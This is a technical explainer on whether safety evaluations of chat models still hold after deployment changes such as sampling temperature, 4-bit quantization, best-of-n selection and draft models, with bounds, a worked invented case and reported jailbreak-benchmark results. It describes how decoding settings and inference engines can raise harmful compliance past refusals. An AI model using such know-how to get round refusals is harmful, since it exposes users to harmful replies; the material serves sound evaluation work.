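# Which Deployed Policy Do Alignment Training and Safety Evaluations Cover?

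## What alignment training optimizes and what a safety evaluation measures

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Before releasing one as a chat assistant, a developer usually puts it through alignment training, which makes harmful replies less likely and replies that people approve of more likely. Safety evaluations then count how often the model still fulfils harmful requests. Whoever later runs the model for users often changes the rule for choosing words or the precision of the stored numbers, or replaces the model with a smaller copy. Each change alters the probabilities of the replies. Whether the safety result still holds depends on what the training optimized and what the evaluation measured.

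### From token scores to a policy

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each position in a reply, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, so that a token v with score z_v gets

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product: the first token's probability given the prompt, times the second token's given the prompt and the first, and so on.

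The reply depends on the picking rule as much as on the scores. Suppose that after a request for help with a burglary, the first token can only be "I", which opens a refusal and has a score of 2, or "Sure", which has a score of 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the software samples from these probabilities, about one reply in eight opens with "Sure". If it uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, every reply opens with "I". The weights, the learned numbers inside the network, are the same in both cases.

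Users thus interact with a policy, the probability distribution over replies that a model and its generation procedure together give for each prompt. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) writes π(·|x) for the model's own distribution over replies to a prompt x, and treats the generation procedure as a function T that maps one distribution over replies to another. It calls π the train-time policy and the output of T the inference-time policy. Users encounter only the inference-time policy. The paper notes that developers rarely use an aligned model as it is. In a commercial service, T can contain a great deal of software. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) counts prompt templates, guardrail filters, quantization tools and serving programs among the separate projects behind a single production call.

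A policy here means an exact model and generation procedure. The evaluated policy is the one someone ran a safety test on, and the deployed policy is the one that answers users.

### The training objective

The standard method of alignment training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe its three phases. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example replies. Next they show people pairs of replies to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model, a second network that gives a score r(x,y) to reply y on prompt x. In the third phase they adjust the language model's weights to maximize

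E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The replies y in the expectation come from π, the policy being trained. The reference model π_ref is normally the fine-tuned model from the first phase. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over replies drawn from π, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues justify this penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only near the replies it was fitted on, and that a policy trained only to maximize reward produces less varied replies. Korbak and Perez (2022) make the second point more strongly in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, arguing that maximizing reward without the penalty inevitably collapses the distribution.

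The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the objective. For a given prompt the objective becomes β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The maximum therefore lies at π = π*.

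Ideal training reweights the reference model's replies. Suppose the reference model replies harmfully to a prompt 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every harmful reply 4 points below every safe one. With β = 1, the odds of a harmful reply fall by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, from 1:4 to about 1:218. With β = 0.5, they fall to about 1:12,000. As β goes to zero, the distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring replies among those to which the reference model gives nonzero probability, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

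Alignment training optimizes whole replies, sampled with the training run's settings. One of these settings is the temperature, which divides the token scores before the softmax. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) derives that at any temperature other than 1, the expectation in a training objective runs over the tempered distribution, which differs from the model's own. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's first stage of reinforcement learning sampled at temperature 1 with a KL coefficient of 0.001. The second stage sampled at 0.7 because higher temperatures produced incoherent text, and it used rewards from preference models only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. The safety reward in that stage shaped replies drawn at 0.7, so an operator who serves the model at 1.0 draws from a different distribution.

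A real training run doesn't reach π* exactly either. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the common algorithms optimize surrogates that only approximate the objective. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps of the first stage. If each round reached its ideal solution under the same reward, two rounds would multiply the original probabilities by exp(2r/β), up to a constant. The penalty therefore no longer ties the final model to the one it started from. Evaluation during training can introduce another policy. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) sampled training replies from the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, and validation replies from those that hold 70%.

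### Two engines, two sets of probabilities

Even at one fixed temperature, "the policy in training" can mean two slightly different policies. Generating replies takes up much of the computation in reinforcement learning, so developers use an inference engine, a program built for fast generation. A separate training engine then recomputes the probabilities of the same tokens to update the weights. The two engines hold the same weights but compute slightly different scores, a gap researchers call training-inference mismatch. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) writes the training engine's scores as z and the inference engine's as z + δ.

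*Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) traces the mismatch between the two engines mainly to parallel computing. Both engines split long sums across processors and then add up the parts, but they split the sums differently. Computers round after each addition, so (a+b)+c and a+(b+c) can differ in the last digits. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists coarser sources: inference engines that run on weights several updates old, samplers that drop improbable tokens without reporting it, and replies whose tokens change when software converts them to text and back.

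The gap is small per token but adds up over a reply. In *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a KL divergence of 0.0008 nats per token (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm) for an ordinary inference engine at 16-bit precision. Over a thousand tokens, that comes to about 0.8 nats. Zhu and colleagues compared the mismatch with how much one training update changes a token's log-probability. The median mismatch was 65–96% as large as that change.

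Small differences can also change which token is chosen. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the inference engine's most probable token was "that", while the training engine's was a colon with a line break, so greedy decoding would have produced different replies from the same weights. As a control, the same study built an inference engine that matches the training engine bit for bit. With the ordinary engine, a 30-billion-parameter model's validation reward rose to 0.293 and then fell to 0.067. With the matched engine, it reached 0.534.

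According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier methods of achieving exact agreement could reduce training throughput by up to 91%, so most production systems accept the mismatch and correct the updates for it. Their own system removes the mismatch at close to normal speed.

Researchers also disagree about which of the two policies training should improve. Most methods treat the training engine's version as the real one and the inference engine's as a flawed copy. In *Sampler Replay*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) do the reverse, because people will use the inference engine's version. Their method feeds the inference engine's recorded intermediate values into the training engine's calculation. On a box-pushing puzzle, with an inference engine running at reduced precision, it reached 55.9% on validation, against 45.6% for an established correction. This approach is attractive for safety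 because it aims to improve something close to the deployed policy, but it only helps developers who know in advance how others will serve the model. All these studies used mathematics and puzzles. They show that the mismatch can ruin a training run, but none measured its effect on refusals.

### Theorems, estimates and assurances

People use "guarantee" for three different things in this area. One is a theorem, such as the closed-form solution above. Given a reward function, a reference model, a positive β and exact maximization, the best policy is π*. The theorem does not establish that a training run reaches π*, or that the reward model gives low scores to everything harmful.

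The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every reply that was possible under π_ref, including any harmful ones, remains possible under π*. Alignment training therefore does not guarantee that harmful replies are absent. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call alignment that keeps every reply possible "support-preserving". A generation procedure can set some probabilities to exactly zero, as greedy decoding does for every token except the top one, but nothing ensures that the remaining reply is safe.

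If a model shows a behaviour with a probability of one in a trillion on a fixed prompt, it is fair to treat the behaviour as absent for that prompt. But users choose their prompts, and some choose them carefully. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves, within a particular formal framework, that for any behaviour a model shows with finite probability, there are prompts that trigger it with a probability that increases with the prompt's length. Such prompts may be hard to find, but their existence means that a tiny rate of the behaviour on ordinary prompts does not limit its rate under attack.

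A statistical estimate is weaker but more useful. If an evaluator draws 400 prompts at random from a population and sees no harmful replies, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful replies is about 0.75%. That limit applies only to the population, policy and labelling method used in the evaluation.

The third kind of guarantee is a developer's assurance, a judgment in words about how safe a product is. Guo and colleagues rate DeepSeek-R1's inherent safety as "moderate", comparable to a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rate the model as superior in safety once DeepSeek adds its risk control system. The two ratings rest on evaluations of different policies, and a person who downloads the weights and runs them at home gets the one rated "moderate".

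### How a refusal evaluation works

Most estimates of this kind come from a simple procedure, which *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) documents in unusual detail. One of its tests uses 400 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of requests that use the tactics of real attempts to get past a model's refusals. The model writes one reply to each prompt, using greedy decoding and a limit of 128 tokens. A judge then reads the request and the reply. The judge can be a person, a classifier or a language model, and in this test it is a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It labels each reply as complying, partly complying, not complying or incoherent, and the first two labels count as fulfilment.

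The result is a compliance rate, the share of requests that the model fulfils. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the rate was 45.0% at its original precision. If the prompts are independent draws, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. Many evaluations instead report the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. A model that refuses everything would have a perfect refusal rate, so Kaya also ran 460 harmless prompts, 210 of them written like jailbreaks. Because judges make mistakes, Kaya labelled 800 replies from another test by hand.

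In symbols, the evaluator computes

(1/n) · Σ_i J(x_i, y_i), with y_i drawn from the evaluated policy,

where J is 1 if the judge labels the reply as fulfilling the request and 0 otherwise. The deployed policy appears nowhere in this formula. The number carries over to users only if the deployed policy gives the same rate on the same prompts, and details that look like bookkeeping can break that. In the hand-labelled test, 85% of the replies from one 4-bit model ran into the 128-token limit, and many of these opened like a refusal and had just begun to comply when the text broke off. A service with a longer limit would have delivered the rest. Greedy decoding hides something too, because it yields a single reply per prompt and so gives no information about the less probable replies that a sampling service will sometimes send.

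Five changes commonly make the deployed policy differ from the evaluated one. An operator may change the sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution over tokens. Quantization stores the weights or intermediate values at lower numerical precision to save memory and time. Distillation trains a smaller student model to imitate the outputs or token probabilities of the original model (the teacher), and the operator deploys the student instead. In best-of-n selection, the service generates n replies and returns the one a scoring model ranks highest. Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small draft model propose tokens, which the target model accepts or rejects.

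## Listing what changed and choosing between a proof, a bound and a new test

A real service often combines several of these changes. Take an invented company, Fernhill, that offers tenants a housing chat assistant. Its engineers downloaded an openly available chat model and tested it at 16-bit precision with greedy decoding. The model fulfilled 8 of 400 harmful requests, a compliance rate of 2%. The engineers then deployed a cheaper and, they hoped, more helpful version. It is a 4-bit build sampled at temperature 0.7, with a draft model for speed and a scoring model that picks the best of four replies. The 2% rate was measured on the evaluated policy. To find out whether it also holds for the policy tenants use, Fernhill first has to list every difference between the two.

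### What belongs in the record

The record starts with the checkpoint, the exact file of weights. A distilled student counts as a different checkpoint, even if it keeps the teacher's name. The developer controls the checkpoint and may later replace the file without changing its name. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) therefore advises evaluators to record a fixed revision and automatically reject any run whose record uses a label that can move to a new revision, such as "main". Customers of a paid service often can't record a fixed revision. Cesarano and Monperrus cite GPT-4, whose accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. Customers had no earlier version to return to and no public list of changes.

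A quantization label such as "INT4" means that each stored number takes up four bits, but it leaves out most of the details that matter. Quantization tools usually divide the weights into groups and round each group on its own scale, so the group size affects the rounding. Some tools choose the scales by running sample text through the model, and some leave sensitive layers at higher precision. According to Verma, identifying a build requires the checkpoint, method, group size, calibration data (the sample text), precision of weights and activations, excluded layers, low-level routines, engine version and hardware. These details are easy to lose. Verma compared a 4-bit build of Qwen3-14B with the original, but his notes no longer show which revision of the build he used or what text its maker had calibrated it on. He presents the result as a finding about that one copy.

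Even the same file can run differently on two machines. Singh, Pflueger and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*, point out that on hardware without 4-bit arithmetic, the software silently converts the numbers back to a higher precision before calculating. This changes the arithmetic that follows, though it doesn't restore what rounding removed. Compilers also merge operations to save time, which changes the order of additions and can enlarge or reduce the quantization error. The host (whoever runs the model for users) chooses the hardware and the build. The build may come from a volunteer with no tie to the host or the developer.

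The list of changes needs a separate entry for cache precision. During generation, an engine stores intermediate values for all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. A host can store this cache at 8 bits while keeping the weights at 16, so it can truthfully say "we serve the 16-bit model" even though it rounds the cached values heavily.

The engine can affect a model's behavior even without quantization. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on five popular engines and a reference library, keeping the weights, prompts, 16-bit precision, greedy decoding and type of GPU the same. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's vulnerability on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts for testing resistance to jailbreaks, varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on the engine. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by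 16.6 points.

Part of the mathematics gap came from defaults that a user would hardly notice. Pape and colleagues applied the chat template, the fixed text and markers that software wraps around each message, themselves. They set Ollama, a program for running models locally, to leave the prompt unchanged, but it still added an extra marker at the start. Removing that marker raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 8.3 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Turning that off raised the reasoning model's accuracy by 11.7 points. The researchers traced causes only on mathematics and science questions, so we don't know how much of the jailbreak gap comes from such defaults. The template field in the record should therefore hold the tokens the model actually received, and "greedy decoding" is an incomplete entry if a penalty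 changed the scores first.

The sampling settings also include any cut-off for improbable tokens and the maximum length of a reply. When Verma raised the length limit from 8 tokens to 1,024, Qwen3-8B's score on the same kind of mathematics problems rose from 0.08% to 93.18%. The host normally sets these values, though many services let users choose the temperature through a programming interface. The system prompt, the instructions the model reads before the user's message, can come from the developer, the host or a business customer.

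If the service selects among several replies, the record must include the number of replies and the exact scoring model. If it uses a draft model, the record must include that model's checkpoint and the acceptance rule. Some rules preserve the target model's distribution, but looser ones can change it because they accept more of the draft's tokens to gain speed.

Who can fill in all these fields depends on who runs the software. Of the 200 engines and services that Pape and colleagues catalogued, 121 were programs that people install on their own machines, where they can inspect nearly everything. Another 51 were managed platforms, whose operators can change hidden components at any time. The remaining 28 were routers, which pass each request to one of several providers or models, so two consecutive requests may reach different policies.

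### Two examples from 2026

Filters and routing can change which model answers. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model through distillation. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and inferred that Fable 5's alignment would be similar.

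That is a reasonable inference for the more than 95% of sessions in which no request goes to Opus 4.8. For flagged requests, it describes Fable 5, although Opus 4.8 writes the answer. Anthropic also reported cyberattack tests in which the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. There, the system blocked flagged requests instead of sending them to Opus 4.8, so the tested policy differed from the one users get.

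The other example is about ability, but it shows how much a score can differ between setups. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games for AI agents. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra reached that score with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

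ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups in relation to an earlier model. The standard setup lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The earlier model's best scores were 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. At the low reasoning setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. A test for dangerous abilities that used only a minimal setup could miss much of what the deployed system can do.

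Fernhill's case is simpler, because it runs its own software and can fill in every line:

| Field | Evaluated policy | Deployed policy | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Chat model, fixed revision | Same | Developer |
| Weights | 16-bit original | 4-bit build | Maker of the build; host picks it |
| Cache precision | 16-bit | Same | Host |
| Chat template | Developer's | Same, compared token by token | Developer, though an engine can alter it |
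| System prompt | Fernhill's | Same | Host |
| Sampling | Greedy, up to 1,024 tokens | Temperature 0.7, same limit | Host, or users where the service allows it |
| Selection | One reply | Best of four | Host |
| Draft model | None | Small model, standard acceptance rule | Host |
| Engine and hardware | One version, one type of GPU | Same, with 4-bit routines | Host |
| Filters and routing | None | None | Host |

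### Three tools for carrying a result over

The evaluated and deployed policies differ in build, temperature, selection step and draft model. Fernhill wants to know how much each difference can change the harm rate, the probability of a harmful reply. For a given prompt, P is the evaluated policy's distribution over replies, Q is the deployed policy's, and H is the set of replies that the judge labels harmful. The two harm rates are P(H) and Q(H).

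The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of replies:

d = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ · Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|.

Since H is one such set, the harm rate changes by at most d. The bound doesn't depend on which replies are in H, so it holds for any judge and for refusal rates too. Over many prompts, the average harm rate changes by at most the average d.

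To apply this to the Fable 5 figures, suppose that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 behave identically until a classifier sends a request to Opus 4.8, and that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Then d is below 0.05 for ordinary traffic, and the share of sessions that show any given behaviour differs by less than 5 percentage points between the two. For people attempting cyberattacks, whom the classifiers should catch, d could be close to 1. The average over ordinary users therefore doesn't limit the difference for someone who looks for the exceptions.

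Adding d is a crude way to bound rare harms. If the evaluated policy replies harmfully once in a thousand times, a d of 0.05 permits a rate of 5.1%, which is 51 times as high. A limit on ratios does better here. Suppose that no reply is more than M times as likely under Q as under P. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful replies gives

Q(H) = Σ_{y in H} Q(y) ≤ M · Σ_{y in H} P(y) = M · P(H).

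With M = 4, a rate of one in a thousand can rise to at most four in a thousand. Best-of-n selection satisfies this condition with M = n relative to drawing a single reply from the same sampler.

Fernhill can't multiply its 2% by four, however, because it evaluated with greedy decoding, which gives every reply except the greedy one a probability of 0. When a service samples, some of those replies become possible, and no finite M can bound an increase from zero.

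The total variation distance d doesn't give a useful bound here either. Suppose the greedy reply is 500 tokens long and the sampling service gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.95. The service then reproduces the whole reply about 7 times in a trillion, so d is practically 1. The harm rate may hardly have changed, since the new replies may only be refusals in different words. But d counts every rewording as a difference, and the bound has to allow for all the new replies being harmful.

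The third tool starts from the KL divergence, which engineers can estimate from the two models' token probabilities. Pinsker's inequality turns it into a limit on d:

d ≤ √(KL / 2).

The inequality holds for the divergence in either direction, as long as it is in nats.

### Why small differences per token give weak bounds

For a whole reply, the KL divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the texts that the first distribution produces. Suppose a quantized build differs from the original by only 0.001 nats per token. Over 500 tokens that adds up to 0.5 nats, and Pinsker's inequality gives

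d ≤ √(0.5 / 2) = 0.5.

A compliance rate of 2% could therefore rise to 52% without violating the bound. For the bound to keep d below 0.01, the divergence over the whole reply would have to be at most 0.0002 nats, or 0.0000004 per token. Ordinary software diverges far more than that. Even the 0.0008 nats per token that Yu, Wang and colleagues measured between engines limits d only to about 0.45 over 500 tokens. Probability ratios can grow even faster. If each token can become at most 1% more likely, a 500-token reply can become 1.01^500, or about 145, times as likely.

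In many cases, rounding errors probably don't line up in favour of harmful replies, but refusals can depend on very few tokens. In the burglary example from the previous section, "Sure" opened 12% of the replies and "I" opened the rest. Suppose a change to the model raises the share of "Sure" to 53% and leaves the probabilities of all later tokens unchanged. The divergence from the original, averaged over replies from the changed model, is then about 0.5 nats, which over 500 tokens is again 0.001 nats per token. The same average can result from tiny, harmless differences scattered across the reply or from a single change that makes the model comply more than half the time.

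For rare harms, we can calculate a tighter limit. Grouping replies into "harmful" and "not harmful" can't increase the KL divergence, so the divergence between the two policies' harm rates is also at most 0.5 nats. With an evaluated harm rate of 2%, the deployed rate could be as high as about 27% if the divergence is averaged over replies from the deployed policy, or about 45% if it is averaged over replies from the evaluated one. Both limits are below 52% but still too high to reassure Fernhill.

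Engineers sometimes measure the average difference between a quantized model and its original on a fixed body of text, such as encyclopedia articles. That average doesn't bound the divergence between the models' replies to harmful requests, because neither model generated the articles and the prompts are different.

### The decision rule

To use a bound, Fernhill needs a ceiling, the highest harm rate it would accept, and it needs to set this before seeing any new results. It also needs to allow for chance in the original evaluation. Let U be the upper confidence limit on the evaluated policy's harm rate. The tools then give

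deployed harm rate ≤ the smaller of U + d and M · U.

If someone can prove that the two distributions are identical, d is 0, M is 1, and U carries over unchanged. If they differ, the old result still holds as long as one of the two bounds stays below the ceiling. Otherwise Fernhill has to test the deployed policy.

Suppose Fernhill sets its ceiling at 5%. With 8 harmful replies among 400, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the harmful reply rate is about 3.6%. A bound can show that the changed policy stays within the ceiling only if d is at most 1.4 percentage points or M is at most about 1.4.

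For the draft model, Fernhill can rely on a proof that speculative decoding, with the standard acceptance rule and exact arithmetic, leaves the target model's distribution unchanged. Fernhill still has to check that its engine implements that rule, because the proof covers the algorithm, not its implementation.

Neither bound gives a useful limit when a service changes its temperature setting to move from greedy decoding to sampling. The bounds don't help with quantization either, because no general theorem limits how far rounding to 4 bits can move a reply's probability, and a measured divergence would have to be far smaller than the gap between two ordinary 16-bit engines to be useful.

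Whether a bound is enough to clear best-of-4 selection depends on the failure rate for single replies. Suppose Fernhill had tested single replies from the 4-bit build at temperature 0.7 and found that it fulfilled 8 of 1,600 harmful requests. The upper limit on the rate would be about 0.9%. Selecting from four replies can at most quadruple that, to 3.6%, which is below the ceiling, so Fernhill could add the selection step without another safety test.

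When several changes follow one another, their values of d add up and their values of M multiply. The sum of the steps' KL divergences, however, doesn't in general limit the divergence from start to finish, even if each one is small. If any step lacks a usable bound, the steps can't be combined into a bound for the whole sequence. Fernhill has two such steps, so it needs a new test.

That test should run on the complete service. Testing the 4-bit build under greedy decoding and the 16-bit model at temperature 0.7 could help explain a rise in harmful replies, but it would leave the 4-bit build at temperature 0.7 untested. Rounding may make a harmful opening slightly more likely without making it the top choice, and only a test that samples from the 4-bit build could reveal this.

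The record stays useful after the test. If Fernhill later swaps in a different draft model and keeps the same acceptance rule, the proof covers the change and the new test result still applies. If it downloads another 4-bit build of the same checkpoint, it has to test again, even if the file has the same label.

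## Changing the sampling temperature

No useful bound relates Fernhill's test results under greedy decoding to its service's behavior at temperature 0.7, so Fernhill has to look at how temperature affects refusals and at what experiments have measured.

At temperature T, the softmax gives a token v the probability

p_T(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w / T).

Dividing the logits by the temperature T is the same as raising each token's original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, higher values flatten it, and lower values sharpen it. As T approaches 0, the most likely token's probability approaches 1. Dividing by zero is impossible, so software treats "temperature 0" as greedy decoding.

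### One decision at several temperatures

Suppose the first token of a reply decides whether the model refuses or complies, and only two tokens are possible. If the model refuses 90% of the time at temperature 1, the odds of refusal are 9 to 1. Sampling at temperature T raises these odds to the power 1/T. At temperature 2 they become √9 to 1, or 3 to 1, a refusal rate of 75%. At temperature 0.5 they become 81 to 1, a refusal rate of 98.8%. The table also includes a prompt that the model refuses 40% of the time at temperature 1.

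| Temperature | Refusal rate, prompt A | Refusal rate, prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 44.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 30.8% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

Greedy decoding turns every prompt's compliance rate into 0% or 100%, so a greedy test misses the compliance on prompt A and the refusals on prompt B.

The average refusal rate over many prompts can rise or fall as the temperature increases. With 90 prompts like A and 10 like B, it is 90% under greedy decoding, 85% at temperature 1 and 72% at temperature 2. With 20 like A and 80 like B, it is 20%, 50% and 51% at the same settings. In this two-token model, a higher temperature moves every prompt's refusal rate towards 50%, so the change in the average depends on how many prompts start above 50% and how many start below.

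A model can start a refusal in many ways, so the greedy reply may not reflect its usual behaviour. Suppose the first word is "Sure" with probability 40%, "I" with 35% and "Sorry" with 25%, and both "I" and "Sorry" open refusals. Sampling from these probabilities gives a refusal 60% of the time, but greedy decoding always picks "Sure".

### Cutting off improbable tokens

A vocabulary also has a long tail of tokens that make no sense in context. Suppose the top token has a probability of 99% and 100,000 tail tokens share the remaining 1% equally, so each has a probability of one in ten million. At temperature 2, each token's weight is the square root of its probability, which is about 0.0003 for each tail token. The tail tokens then have a total weight of about 32, compared with about 1 for the top token, so the software samples a nonsensical token 97% of the time.

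Operators therefore usually truncate the distribution. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p adds tokens in order of probability, from the highest down, until their total probability reaches p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, so it tends to keep fewer tokens when the top token's probability is high.

Two services with the same temperature and top-p settings can have very different compliance rates if they apply those settings in a different order. Gemini models apply top-k, then top-p, then temperature, according to the documentation of Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. Suppose a prompt gives a refusal token a probability of 95% and a compliance token 5%, and top-p is 0.95. If the software applies top-p first, it keeps only the refusal token, so the model never complies at any temperature. If it applies a temperature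 of 2 first, the refusal token's probability drops to 81%, top-p keeps both tokens, and the model complies 19% of the time.

A mild cut-off may also fail to keep text readable at high temperatures. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) first ran Llama-3.1-8B with its default top-p of 0.9. Their detector flagged 70.5% of its replies as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2.0. They then switched Llama to a stricter truncation method and kept the recommended settings for the other models.

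### Tempering tokens and tempering whole replies

Sampling software applies the temperature to one token at a time. Applying it to whole replies, by raising each reply's probability to the power 1/T, would give a different distribution.

Suppose that at temperature 1 a refusal opening has a probability of 60% and leads to ten equally likely wordings, so each complete refusal has a probability of 6%. "Sure" has a probability of 40% and leads to a single fixed reply. If a temperature of 0.5 is applied token by token, the two openings are weighted by 0.6² and 0.4², and the model refuses 69% of the time. If it is applied to whole replies, the refusals have a total weight of 10 × 0.06² against 0.4² for the compliant reply, and the model refuses only 18% of the time because the probability of refusing is split among ten wordings.

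The ideal trained policy π* is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). If a service applied temperature to whole replies, the result would be proportional to π_ref^(1/T) · exp(r/(βT)). At temperature 2, the service would then behave like a model trained with twice the KL penalty against a flattened reference model. Token-by-token sampling doesn't generally produce this distribution, so evaluators can't predict the refusal rate at a new temperature from the training objective and have to measure it.

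### How often the label changes

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks, without added jailbreak text, to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 replies. Larsen used no system prompt and no truncation, and allowed up to 512 tokens per reply. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every reply as refusing, partly complying or complying.

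Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts received more than one label across their 20 replies. Those replies include five at each of four temperatures, which a single service wouldn't mix. The table therefore also gives the share of prompts whose label changed among the five replies at one temperature.

| Model | Greedy | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
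| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B more than quadruples between greedy decoding and temperature 1.0, while Qwen 3 8B's hardly changes above 0.3. Some of the flips are only between refusing and partly complying. The average share of prompts that flip across all 20 replies is 24.9%, but it falls to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal and to 17.8% if it counts as compliance.

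The flips are most common on requests where the right answer is unclear. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. Of the 112 prompts about copyrighted text, 89.3% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. These groups are rough because Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword. Still, a service whose users often ask for song lyrics would probably have more flips than one whose users don't.

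Between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts flipped even under greedy decoding, which should give the same reply every time. One cause is rounding differences that arise when an inference engine groups requests differently. Llama 3.1 8B produced five identical greedy replies for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%.

Inconsistent judging also causes some flips. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 prompts, yet the judge gave mixed labels on 9 of them. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it could account for about 51 of that model's 81 greedy flips, though prompts with identical replies may not be typical. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels on only 1 of 643 such prompts. Larsen left the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, so an evaluation record should include the judge's temperature as well as the model's.

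Larsen also found that a single greedy reply from Llama 3.1 8B has the same label as the majority of five greedy replies for 98.7% of prompts, so greedy tests are fairly repeatable. At temperature 1.0, this agreement drops to 90.3%, which affects how many samples a test should draw.

### What happens to the average

More flips don't necessarily mean more compliance. In Larsen's experiment, the compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that the high temperature made replies less coherent, so they failed to engage with the request. This is plausible because sampling didn't exclude unlikely tokens and the judge had no label for incoherent text. Models may also have refused more often on prompts they usually answer, as with prompt B above. The 3.0% rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it would be a poor reason to raise a service's temperature.

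Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, compared greedy decoding with temperature 0.7, the same change as Fernhill's. At temperature 0.7 they also used min-p truncation with a threshold of 0.1. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two ordinary instruction datasets. They repeated each training run with five random seeds and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. They counted how many of 440 unsafe instructions each copy fulfilled.

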